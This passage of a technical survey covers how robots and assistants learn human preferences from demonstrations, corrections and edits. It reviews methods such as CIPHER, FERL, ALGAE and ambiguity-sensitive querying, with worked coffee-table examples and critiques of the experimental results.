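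The researchers tested vague instructions using six preferences for staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Each instruction left out either the object ("stay away") or the relation ("table"). The language model, GPT-5, included the right completion among its suggestions 76.4% of the time, usually making only one suggestion. Random guessing would be right about 42% of the time, since there are three possible objects or two possible relations. Comparing the paths therefore helps, but the model still missed the right completion nearly a quarter of the time.

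*Masked IRL* with completed instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate on new preferences than the older method with vague instructions. This somewhat overstates how well the method performs, because the researchers queried GPT-5 in five rounds and trained on the most accurate round.

In the real-robot test, two experts guided an arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to choose the best path from a set, then measured how far that path fell short of the true best one. The shortfall was 44.8% smaller than with the older method when the masks came from the language model, and 59.4% smaller when the masks were perfect. The benefit therefore carried over to human movements, though better masks would have increased it.

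### Edits to a draft

A writing assistant has an exact record of its proposal and of what the person did with it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use this record to infer preferences about style. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows for each new document:

1. Find the most similar past documents, along with the preference stored for each.
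2. Have a language model merge these preferences into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and write a draft that follows it.
3. After the user has edited the draft, count the tokens (words or parts of words) that they inserted, deleted or replaced.
4. If the count exceeds a set tolerance, ask the language model which preference would explain the edits, and store its answer. Otherwise, store the description that produced the draft.

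CIPHER stores the preferences it infers as text instead of in model weights, so the user can read and correct them. It also leaves the language model unchanged, which avoids the expense of training a separate model for each user. Because it looks up similar documents, it can learn that someone wants an informal tone with friends and a formal one with superiors.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with 200 documents for each task. GPT-4 simulated a user with a different hidden preference for each kind of document, such as news articles retold for young children or encyclopedia pages turned into bullet points. CIPHER had to infer which documents shared a preference. On both tasks, its drafts needed less total editing than those of any method it was compared with.

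The inferred preferences also resembled the hidden ones, though the test for this was lenient. An inferred preference counted as correct if it was closer to the hidden preference for that kind of document than to those for the other kinds, of which there were at most four.

Gao and colleagues assume that every edit comes from a hidden preference, but real users also correct mistakes. If someone changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" because the draft had the wrong day, a language model that has to explain the edit as a preference may invent one. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Changing "Regards" to "Love" at the end of an email replaces one word, which may fall within CIPHER's tolerance for small edits. CIPHER would then store the preference it used to write the draft, as if the user had accepted the draft unchanged.

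### Compared with what?

The same behaviour can support opposite conclusions depending on what it is compared with. Suppose that on a crowded table the demonstrator's favourite route has 12 steps, one of them near the laptop. If the robot had planned a direct path of 10 steps, 4 of them near the laptop, the demonstrator would have to push the cup away from the laptop, and the rule that updates every weight would lower the laptop weight by 0.75. If an overcautious robot had instead planned an 18-step loop that never came near the laptop, the demonstrator would have to push the cup closer to it, and the same rule would raise the weight by 0.25. The second update may be right if the robot had exaggerated the penalty, but it would be wrong to conclude that the demonstrator likes laptops.

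A shortest path is a poor reference if something blocks it, because the detour is then unavoidable. *Masked IRL* could hardly have revealed this problem in its simulations, because it created the demonstrations by adding random bends to shortest paths.

A demonstration that matches the reference does not show that the demonstrator is indifferent, because the reference may already satisfy their preference. If the laptop is in a far corner of the table, for example, the shortest path already avoids it, so a demonstrator who worries about laptops will take the same path as one who doesn't.

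### When nobody objects

Someone who leaves a robot's plan or a draft alone has not necessarily approved it. If the person doesn't push the robot, the corrected and planned paths are identical, so Bajcsy and colleagues' rule leaves the weights unchanged. CIPHER instead counts a nearly untouched draft as evidence for the inferred preference used to write it. This was reasonable in the experiments, because the simulated user checked each draft against its preference and left it alone only if it matched. A real user who likes bullet points may send a draft in full paragraphs because a meeting is about to start and there is no time to edit. CIPHER would then store the wrong preference and use it again for the next similar document.

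Effort alone can explain why someone lets a mistake pass. On the original coffee table, the detour is better by 2 for the demonstrator. If they rate the effort of pushing the arm at 3 on the same scale, they will let it carry the cup past the laptop, even though they mind.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people left a robot's mistakes uncorrected. Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm as it put 64 coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. The robot was set to get 75% of the placements right without help for half of the participants, and 25% for the other half. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded.

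People failed to correct 11.3% of the mistakes the poor robot was about to make, but only 2.8% of the good robot's. They also interrupted 9.8% of the placements the good robot would have got right, compared with 2.0% for the poor one. Wang and colleagues had expected the reverse, thinking people would trust a good robot and leave it alone. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

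These rates show how much a learner can infer when nobody intervenes. The poor robot was set to fail on 75% of its placements. Participants left uncorrected 11.3% of those failures (8.5% of all placements) and 98% of the placements it would have got right (24.5% of all placements). So about 26% of its uncorrected placements were failures. For the good robot, the figure was about 1%.

Wang and colleagues report very different figures, 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, and advise learners to be more wary of treating silence as approval when a robot is good. Averaging over participants can't explain a discrepancy this large. Their other rates support the opposite advice, that silence is weaker evidence of approval when the robot is poor.

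All the participants knew which hole was correct, and they had a financial reason to speak up. A cup that passes slightly too close to a laptop is less obviously a mistake, and people at home would probably leave more of those mistakes uncorrected.

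## When the feature is missing from the learner's list

A reward of the form w·φ can only express preferences about the features in φ. Suppose the learner at the coffee table measures path length and cup height but has no feature for laptops. The demonstrator takes the detour around the laptop on 88% of trips, as before. Reaching around the laptop is easier with a raised arm, so they also lift the cup for 8 of the detour's 12 steps, even though they don't care how high it is. On the direct path they keep the cup low.

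The learner has to explain why this person usually accepts two extra steps. With the weight on length fixed at −1 and β at 1, the detour's reward must be 2 higher than the straight path's, and the only other difference the learner can measure is the lifting. It therefore gives each lifted step a weight of +0.5, since −2 + 8 × 0.5 = 2. These weights predict the share of detours exactly. But a machine that acts on them carries the coffee straight past the laptop, because it earns −5 by going straight with the cup raised the whole way and −6 by taking the detour with the cup raised.

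The possible harm depends on how much of the demonstrator's reward lies outside the list. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, call this amount the teaching risk. They scale the true weights to a unit vector and measure the size of the part the learner cannot see. If the true weights are −1 on length and −1 on the laptop, each becomes −0.71, and a learner without the laptop feature has a teaching risk of 0.71.

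Abbeel and Ng guarantee that a learner who matches the demonstrator's feature totals does equally well. When a feature is missing from the learner's list, this guarantee covers only the listed features. Haug and colleagues show that a learner who matches only those can fall short by up to the teaching risk times the distance between its full feature totals and the demonstrator's. For example, two 12-step routes look identical to the learner if they differ only in that one has 4 more steps near the laptop. Their scaled rewards differ by 0.71 × 4 = 2.8, the largest gap the bound allows.

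A better demonstration can even leave such a learner free to do worse. In one example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can detect only the middle cell. The best behaviour is to go to the right-hand end, but a learner that matches this behaviour only on the middle cell could equally go to the left-hand end. A demonstrator who moves between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour earns less, but limits how badly the learner can do.

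### When no weights fit the behaviour

When the learner's list lacks a feature that a competent person cares about, that person should look mistaken to the learner. Haug and colleagues prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best behaviour is not optimal under any reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the achievable feature totals form a region with a smooth boundary. With only a few routes, the region has corners, and the best route can also be best under wrong weights that the learner can express.

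Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this idea to detect missing features. Instead of fixing the rationality parameter β, their learner estimates it together with the weights:

P(w, β | τ) ∝ P(w, β) · exp(β w·φ(τ)) / Z(w, β)

Here Z is again the sum over the available trajectories. The vector w must have length 1, because otherwise a larger w could stand in for a larger β. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every w, the learner concludes that its features cannot explain the demonstration. It can then ask for clarification or discard the demonstration. Even without a threshold, the learner discounts such demonstrations to some extent, because at β = 0 every w predicts the same random behaviour, so the demonstration doesn't change the learner's beliefs about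 w.

Suppose the learner considers four routes on the coffee table: direct or detour, each with the cup low or lifted for 8 steps. If it learns only from the trips with the laptop, its best estimate of β is about 1.0, and it infers that the demonstrator likes long routes and lifted cups. If it learns only from the trips on the clear table, the estimate is again 1.0, but it infers the opposite preferences. When the learner pools equal numbers of both, the estimate drops to 0, as if the demonstrator picked among the four routes at random. Adding the laptop feature raises it to 1.4. So as long as the scene stays the same, the learner can credit the wrong features without anyone noticing.

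In the experiments, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, across a laptop. The learner's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. To approximate Z, the researchers used 1,500 sampled trajectories, each optimised for a random set of weights.

When demonstrators were told to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature that was not on the learner's list, β was low for all weights, and pooling the demonstrations made this clearer. Both results are what the method should produce.

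The researchers then repeated the second instruction from a different starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from these the learner confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their body, regardless of the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. Pooling all 12 lowered the learner's confidence, but the laptop remained the favoured explanation.

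The method can also wrongly indicate that a feature is missing. In one case, people were told to keep the cup close to the table, and the learner's list included this feature. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the best path lowered the cup immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations looked poorly explained. The learner identified the preference only after combining all 12 demonstrations. A low β can mean that the learner defines a feature differently from the person, or that the demonstrator was careless.

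### Separating a gap from carelessness

A careless demonstrator who picks among the four routes at random also gives an estimate of β = 0 on the pooled trips. Fitting β separately to the trips at each table distinguishes the two cases. The estimate stays near 0 at both tables for the careless demonstrator but rises to 1.0 at each for the one who avoids laptops. If behaviour is orderly within each scene but looks random across scenes, something that differs between the scenes probably matters, even if it isn't on the learner's list. This check needs repeated trips in each scene, and a change of mind between the scenes would produce the same pattern. The check also doesn't help if the demonstrator is careless about only one feature.

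For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push with the weakest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. The estimate of β is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two strengths. If someone pushes with strength 5 and the weakest equivalent push is 4.9, the difference is about 1. If the weakest equivalent push is 1, the difference is 24, so the estimate is about 1/24 as large. In the second case, the person was probably trying to change something that isn't on the list, such as the angle of the cup. The robot then scales down its usual update from a correction according to the probability that its features explain the push.

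In a study with 12 other participants, this reduced regret when people corrected something missing from the list (p = 0.001). Regret here is the distance between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired path. When the feature was on the list, the researchers found no significant difference from a robot that always trusted the push. The method prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

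### Teaching a new feature directly

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot ask for a new kind of input when β is low. The person provides feature traces, short movements along which the missing feature steadily decreases. To teach the robot about the laptop, they place its hand above the laptop and move the hand away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

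A neural network then learns a function φ(s), with values between 0 and 1, that puts the states in each trace in the right order. For an earlier state s and a later state s′ in the same trace, the model is:

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training maximizes the probability of the observed orderings. It also treats the starting states of different traces as equal, and likewise the final states, so that all traces share a scale. Ten short traces of 39 states each provide 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 pairs treated as equal. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then updates that weight using the push it could not explain.

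The researchers tested FERL on a robot arm in three tasks, each with one missing feature. They compared it with a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL. The network also received the known features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states, compared with 39 for the traces. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. One likely reason is that a demonstration has to show both what matters and how much, while a trace isolates one feature. Traces also include states that a good demonstration avoids, such as those directly above a laptop.

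Twelve people with no experience of FERL then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to untrained ones, and rewards built on them still beat the demonstration-based network. But all the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot away because it makes them uneasy may not know which movements would demonstrate that unease.

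When FERL's network received both positions and orientations, it learned accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained it on one or the other. By choosing which, they gave the learner some information about the missing feature. A later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), applies the method before any correction has occurred. The person teaches each feature separately and then demonstrates the whole task.

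### Asking a language model what is missing

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (ALGAE), replace the person's traces with a language model's suggestions. Their learner starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal, and repeats the following steps:

1. Fit the weights to the demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL.
2. Compute the best path under these weights.
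3. Compare this path with a demonstration, and stop if they are close enough.
4. Otherwise, give the language model both paths and the current list, and ask for one new feature that explains the difference.
5. Have the language model write code that computes the feature, and add it to the list.

Unlike PLGA's prompt, ALGAE's contains both the demonstration and a reference trajectory. The reference trajectory is the learner's own best attempt, so it improves from round to round. In the coffee table example, the first attempt would be the direct path, and the model might suggest the distance to the laptop as a feature. If it suggested the height of the cup instead, the next attempt would be a direct path with the cup raised. That path would still differ from the demonstration, so ALGAE would prompt the model again. However, the height feature would stay on the list, because ALGAE never removes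 features.

Peng and colleagues tested the loop with GPT-4o on small grids and on a simulated robot arm carrying coffee, removing one feature at a time. On the grids, the loop scored between 0.99 and 1.00, where 0 is the worst possible path and 1 is the best. The table gives the scores for the robot arm when the goal had moved since the demonstrations.

| Method | Distance from laptop | Height above table | Cup upright | Distance from person |
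|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Language model lists all features at once | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Language model also sets the weights | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Reward learned from the raw state | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Random path | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The contrast clearly helped with the laptop. The researchers report that ALGAE did best on every feature, but for the distance from the person, it did no better than a language model that set the features and weights without seeing a demonstration. Each score comes from only five test scenes and three runs. With two features missing, ALGAE improved over successive rounds, which a single list from the language model cannot do.

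The stopping rule in step 3 is a bigger weakness, because the researchers compared the two paths using the true features, including the missing one. The experiments therefore show that a language model can often name a missing feature once something else has established that one is missing. In a home, a person would have to judge whether the robot's behaviour was right, or the learner would need a test, such as checking for a low β. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that ALGAE works only if the language model's expectations agree with the desired behaviour.

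### The cost of a longer list

Giving the learner every feature it could possibly need can work badly, as the table shows. The raw state of the robot arm has 97 numbers, including the positions of the laptop and the person, yet the reward learned from it did about as well as a random path. The lists that the language model wrote in one go also contained many irrelevant features. On a real robot in a cluttered room, these lists included the robot's position relative to every object, and ALGAE's lead over the language model alone grew.

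A longer list of features can explain more behaviour, including coincidences. Suppose the list contains twenty irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as whether a lamp is on, and each has an even chance of being true on any trip. After five trips, any one of them has a 1 in 16 chance of separating the detours perfectly from the direct trips. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 72%, falling to 4% after ten trips. A longer list needs more demonstrations, and until it has them, an accidental match also raises the estimate of β. Bobu and colleagues warn that richer sets of hypotheses make gaps harder to detect, because some hypothesis can explain almost any single input.

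Searching a long list also takes a lot of computation. Merker and colleagues consider every subset of features that the demonstrations might have left underspecified, which means 32 subsets for 5 features but over a million for 20, so they first use a language model to shorten the list. Their method and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which directs its questions to underspecified features, both assume that someone has supplied a list of candidates, so neither can ask about laptops if the list leaves them out.

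*GRACE* (2025) avoids a fixed list by having a language model write the whole reward as a Python program, based on expert demonstrations. A person can then read the program and see whether it refers to the laptop or the lamp.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that can also remove features from the list or broaden them. When a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds a laptop feature, widens it to cover all electronics, and removes an irrelevant bowl feature. The demonstrations then determine only the weights. In tests on simple grids, ALGAE scored 1.00 when the list's only fault was a missing feature and 0.95 when it was an irrelevant one, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. The irrelevant feature may have done little harm because the grids were small and the demonstrations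 came from a simulated expert.

Removing features is also risky. FLEX uses the language model to judge whether each feature is still relevant given the correction, but people usually mention only what has just gone wrong. Someone who complains about the laptop may also want the cup kept away from a sleeping child. If the language model removes the distance to the child because the complaint did not mention it, the learner will have to attribute the next detour around the child to something else.

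## Indifference or inattention

Demonstrations may reveal little about a feature even when it is on the learner's list. Suppose the demonstrator carries ten cups of coffee across the table, some close to the laptop and others far from it. The demonstrator may not mind how close the coffee gets, or may mind but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. A learner that assumes indifference will carry coffee past the keyboard whenever that is convenient, which does harm if the demonstrator was only inattentive.

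### A rationality parameter for each feature

The noisily rational model has a single β, so carelessness affects every feature equally. Merker and colleagues instead give each feature i its own parameter:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i w_i φ_i(τ))

The sum runs over the features, and β_i measures how consistently the demonstrator attends to feature i. The weights appear only in the products β_i w_i, so only these products can be inferred from behaviour. The product is zero whether the demonstrator is indifferent to feature i (w_i = 0) or completely inattentive to it (β_i = 0), so both cases produce the same behaviour, and observing more trips will not distinguish them.

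Suppose one 12-step route passes near the laptop for 4 steps and another 12-step route never does. If the product of β_i and the laptop's weight is zero, the demonstrator takes each route half the time. With a weight of −1 and β_i = 1, they pass near the laptop on 1.8% of trips. With the same weight and β_i = 0.5, they do so on 12% of trips, the same as a fully attentive person with a weight of −0.5.

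With a single unknown β, the learner cannot determine only the overall scale of the weights. With a separate unknown β_i for each feature, it also cannot determine the ratios between the weights, so it cannot tell whether the laptop matters more than the tilt of the cup. It can still infer the direction of a preference as long as β_i is above zero.

Analysts of choice surveys face the same difficulty. To estimate how many respondents ignored an attribute, such as the price, they often fit a model that includes a group whose weight on that attribute is exactly zero. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that this method confuses ignoring an attribute with ordinary differences in taste. When they also let the weights vary between people, the estimated share who ignored an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero.

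### Changing what the person attends to

The learner can separate the two explanations if something changes the person's attention without changing their preferences. Raising β_i changes behaviour unless w_i is zero. According to *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025), economists usually rely on one factor that affects only attention and another that affects only choice. The paper's method doesn't need a factor that affects only attention, but it has to compare sequences of decisions by the same households.

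American shops usually display prices without sales tax. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) drew shoppers' attention to the tax by posting the tax-inclusive prices of 750 products in a grocery store for three weeks. Demand for those products fell by 8%. An observer of the earlier purchases might have concluded that shoppers did not mind the tax, when many had not been thinking about it.

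A reply with the same main title, *Salience and taxation* (2012), points out that the tags also gave some shoppers new information. In the original researchers' survey, 20% of shoppers wrongly believed that toothpaste was untaxed. The reply attributes 31% of the fall in sales to correcting such beliefs. A robot's question about the laptop could have a similar side effect if it makes the demonstrator think the laptop is in more danger than they had realised.

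### Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), finds the features that the demonstrator may have neglected and then asks about them:

1. Calculate how much each feature's total varies across the first demonstrations.
2. Compare this variance with two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who optimise the feature and one for demonstrators who ignore it.
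3. Find the set of neglected features that best explains all the variances.
4. Name these features to the person and ask for further demonstrations that focus on them.
5. Fit one set of weights to all the demonstrations, with different values of β_i for the original and the requested ones.

The reference distributions are necessary because a variance means little by itself. A spread of 5 centimetres might be large for the height of a cup but small for its distance from a person. Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who optimised every possible subset of the features. They repeatedly drew ten demonstrations from each demonstrator and recorded the variance of each feature. With the two 12-step routes, the expected variance in steps near the laptop is 4 for a demonstrator who ignores the laptop and 0.28 for one who attends to it and has a weight of −1.

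Step 3 applies Bayes' rule to each possible set of ignored features, multiplying the likelihoods of the variances. Suppose the variance for the laptop is eight times as likely if the demonstrator ignored it, and the variance for the cup's tilt is five times as likely if they attended to it. If all four sets are equally probable beforehand, the probability that the demonstrator ignored only the laptop is 40/54, or 74%.

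The prior comes from GPT-5.2, the language model that shortens the list of features. It removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task, so if this demonstrator cares about a vase that most people would ignore, ASQ may drop the vase without asking.

In step 4, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. If the person then attends to the laptop, β_i is no longer zero and their behaviour becomes informative. Three requested trips that all avoid the laptop have a 95% probability if the weight is −1 and a 12.5% probability if it is 0, so seeing them multiplies the odds that the person cares by 7.6.

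Step 5 keeps the first demonstrations from diluting this evidence. Suppose five of the original ten trips passed near the laptop and none of the three requested ones did. A learner that pools all 13 trips counts 5 close passes and estimates a weight of −0.12. ASQ uses a low β_i for the laptop in the original trips and a high one in the requested trips, so its estimate depends mainly on the requested ones. It does the reverse for all other features, because the person may have neglected those features while concentrating on the laptop.

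If the laptop always stands in a far corner, its distance from the cup hardly varies, and the variance test will probably count that distance as one the demonstrator controlled carefully. Merker and colleagues list features that stay constant among the causes of underspecification, but a test for high variance would tend to miss them. They also assume that the variances of different features are independent, though they acknowledge that features are often correlated.

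### Simulated tests

In the main simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup across a table. The four features that mattered were the distances from a laptop and a person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup was. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five in response to the robot's requests. The researchers scored a learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest, as a fraction of the true reward's range across all test trajectories.

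With one neglected feature, ASQ outperformed methods that queried random features, whichever feature was neglected, and came close to a version given the neglected feature in advance. With two neglected features, ASQ still did better than the random methods, but the size of its advantage depended on the pair. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the learned reward was already good before any query, because trajectories that did well on the other three features also tended to do well on height. ASQ still matched or beat the random methods after the researchers added four irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork.

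However, the simulated demonstrator cared about every feature it neglected. It was indifferent only to the irrelevant objects, which the language model was supposed to remove before the variance test. The simulations therefore show that ASQ can correct for inattention, but they hardly test whether it can recognise indifference.

### A study with a real robot

Twelve people then taught a Franka robot arm to carry a mug. Each gave demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for a demonstration without giving any guidance. In another, it first performed the task as it had learned it so far. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two features, the distance from a person and the distance from a laptop. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured the change in the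 learned reward's score.

| Condition | Change in score | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 |
| Watching the robot first | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| Explanation naming the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 |

The difference in scores between conditions was statistically significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001), but small, at about 4% of the full range. The differences in workload were not significant. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

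The weighting in step 5 accounts for most of the benefit. When the researchers left it out, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the score by −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, since otherwise the learner cannot determine what the person was attending to. This is true of the requested demonstrations, but the learner could discount the laptop in the original ones as soon as it had diagnosed the neglect, whatever it then told the person. The reported comparison doesn't separate the effect of weighting the original demonstrations from that of weighting the requested ones.

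The explanation changed people's behaviour. When the robot asked about the distance from the person, participants differed much more in how they handled the other features. The standard deviation of their average distance from the laptop was 3.4 times as large as without guidance. They also differed more on the feature the robot had named. Some took the request to mean they should demonstrate a safe working distance, and others that they should stay as far away as possible. Averaged over participants, the distance from the named object hardly changed.

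The study leaves the original question partly open. The researchers told all participants that the four goals mattered and reminded them before each condition, so nobody was indifferent. The explanation always named the right feature, so a wrong diagnosis never misled anyone. Because the initial demonstrations were fixed, the study did not test whether ASQ can detect a real person's inattention. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters, then request demonstrations. This would address indifference more directly.

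### Asking for a choice instead

*Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by the same researchers, uses the same diagnosis but has the person choose between two trajectories. The learner keeps its estimates for features that the demonstrations covered well, discards those for the neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest expected information gain. In simulation, this method scored 13.0% higher than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten.

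In a new study with 12 participants, correcting the estimates and naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward significantly, and doing both helped more than the two separate effects added together. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for the people who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study. But the researchers again told participants the goals and gave the learner the correct diagnosis.

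In the simulations with a single neglected feature, naming it helped during the first few questions, but the score later declined. Someone who considers only the laptop when comparing two paths will keep choosing the path further from it. The learner then keeps raising the laptop's importance relative to the other features, because the answers don't show how the person would weigh it against them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. The researchers suggest widening the person's attention again as the uncertainty shrinks, but have not tested this.

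### Two kinds of variation

With their change indicator, Peng and colleagues treat a difference in behaviour between two scenes as a sign of a hidden preference, while Merker and colleagues treat variation across repetitions as a sign that the person didn't care or wasn't paying attention. The two readings are compatible, because a person who cares about a feature of the scene varies their path to keep that feature steady.

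Suppose the laptop is on the straight line across the table on one trip, 10 centimetres to the left of the line on another, and 30 centimetres to the left on a third. We treat the laptop as a point. The table below shows how three demonstrators might respond.

| Demonstrator | Shift of the path to the right (cm) | Closest distance to the laptop (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps clear of the laptop | 30, 20, 0 | 30, 30, 30 |
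| Always goes straight | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 30 |
| Wanders | 15, 0, 25 | 15, 10, 55 |

The demonstrator who keeps clear of the laptop changes path whenever it moves, so their distance from it stays the same. With either method, the learner should conclude that this person cares. The wanderer's path varies almost as much, but not in response to the laptop, so the distance varies too. The demonstrator who always goes straight takes the same path each time, so the distance varies as the laptop moves. The learner needs to ask whether the demonstrator is indifferent or inattentive only in the last two cases.

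The same distinction applies to the detours in the original example, which look random if the learner pools the trips with and without the laptop. The laptop's presence accounts for 58% of the variance in the choices of the person who avoids laptops, but none of the variance for someone who picks a route at random. A single pair of trips isn't enough to tell these two people apart, because the random demonstrator's two routes will differ half the time and trigger the change indicator.

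Attention can also depend on the scene. A demonstrator might notice the laptop, and detour around it, only when its screen is lit. This change still shows that they care, because if they didn't, noticing the laptop would give them no reason to detour.

### Planning with a simplified picture

People overlook things they care about partly because planning takes effort. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose which parts of a task to represent before, or while, they plan. They define the value of a simplified representation c as

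VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan for someone who considers only the elements in c, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real task, and |c| is the number of elements in c. An element is worth including only if it improves the plan by more than the effort of thinking about it.

The researchers tested this with mazes in which seven obstacles stood between a start and a goal. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported being more aware of the obstacles the model predicted they would include. In another experiment, the obstacles disappeared once people began to move, and 78 participants later had to say which of two places had held an obstacle. Some obstacles in these mazes were far from the best path but still mattered for choosing it. The model predicted people's accuracy and confidence,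 even after the researchers accounted for how close each obstacle was to the path.

Two control groups separated the effects of planning from those of looking and moving. In one, 88 people viewed the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and in the other, 80 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. What these groups remembered could not fully explain what the planners remembered. In another version, people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them, and the model predicted which ones they looked at and for how long.

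Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good simplification without first considering everything. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people build the simplification as they go. They imagine the next part of the movement, look where it leads, and add the objects that seem relevant. Working this way, the paper's model makes good predictions from a small share of the objects.

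If features such as laptops work like obstacles in a maze, then inattention is weak evidence about preferences. On the original coffee table, the demonstrator loses 2 by taking the direct path instead of the detour. If the effort of thinking about the laptop is equivalent to a loss of 1, they should include it, and if it is equivalent to a loss of 3, they should leave it out. People are therefore more likely to neglect mild preferences than strong ones. Merker and colleagues' model cannot use this evidence because it treats β_i and w_i as unrelated. But the obstacles in the maze experiments physically blocked the way, so the experiments don't show whether people simplify their own preferences in the same way.

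### Showing and doing

People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a person who is teaching as choosing a trajectory j according to how well it would convey the reward R to an observer:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

P_observing is the probability an observer would assign to R after seeing j, if the observer assumed the person was simply doing the task. A higher α means the teacher chooses more carefully.

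Suppose the demonstrator can go straight past the laptop, take the 12-step detour, or take a wider detour of 14 steps. Someone who avoids laptops and is only doing the task takes the wider detour 11% of the time at β = 1. If they want an observer to distinguish them from someone with no preference about laptops, they take each detour 47% of the time at α = 1, because the two detours are equally convincing.

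In the first of two experiments, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and half for how well a partner did after watching them. When a route could reveal the goal early, participants who were teaching a partner chose it 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the others.

In the second experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. People who were teaching crossed a greater variety of safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. Teachers revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people only doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm assumes that people are just doing the task, but it still inferred the rewards more accurately from the teachers'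 demonstrations.

This advantage may not extend to inferring how strong a preference is. The tiles had only two possible values, so the algorithm mainly had to identify which colours were dangerous. If the demonstrator at the coffee table takes the 12-step and 14-step detours equally often, an algorithm that assumes they are just doing the task will infer that they don't mind extra steps.

Variation is also stronger evidence of indifference when the demonstrator is teaching. The people who walked over several safe colours were showing that the colour of those tiles did not matter. A demonstrator who knows that the robot is unsure about the laptop may pass close to it on one trip and far from it on the next, to show that either is fine. The same variation in the first ten trips, before anyone had mentioned the laptop, could just as well have come from inattention.

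## A new preference or a person still learning

For two weeks, the demonstrator carries most cups of coffee straight past the laptop. In the third week they start going around it, although the table and the instruction haven't changed. Most of the methods described so far assume a single set of feature weights, so a learner using them has to average over the change. If the demonstrator makes the same number of trips each week, and takes the detour on 12% of them in the first two weeks and 88% in the third, the overall share is 37%. With the usual weight of −1 on length, this gives a laptop weight of −0.37. A machine with that weight goes straight past the laptop, because the reward is −11.5 for the direct path and −12 for the detour, even though the demonstrator now usually takes the detour.

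### Three explanations for one change

At least three things could have happened in the third week.

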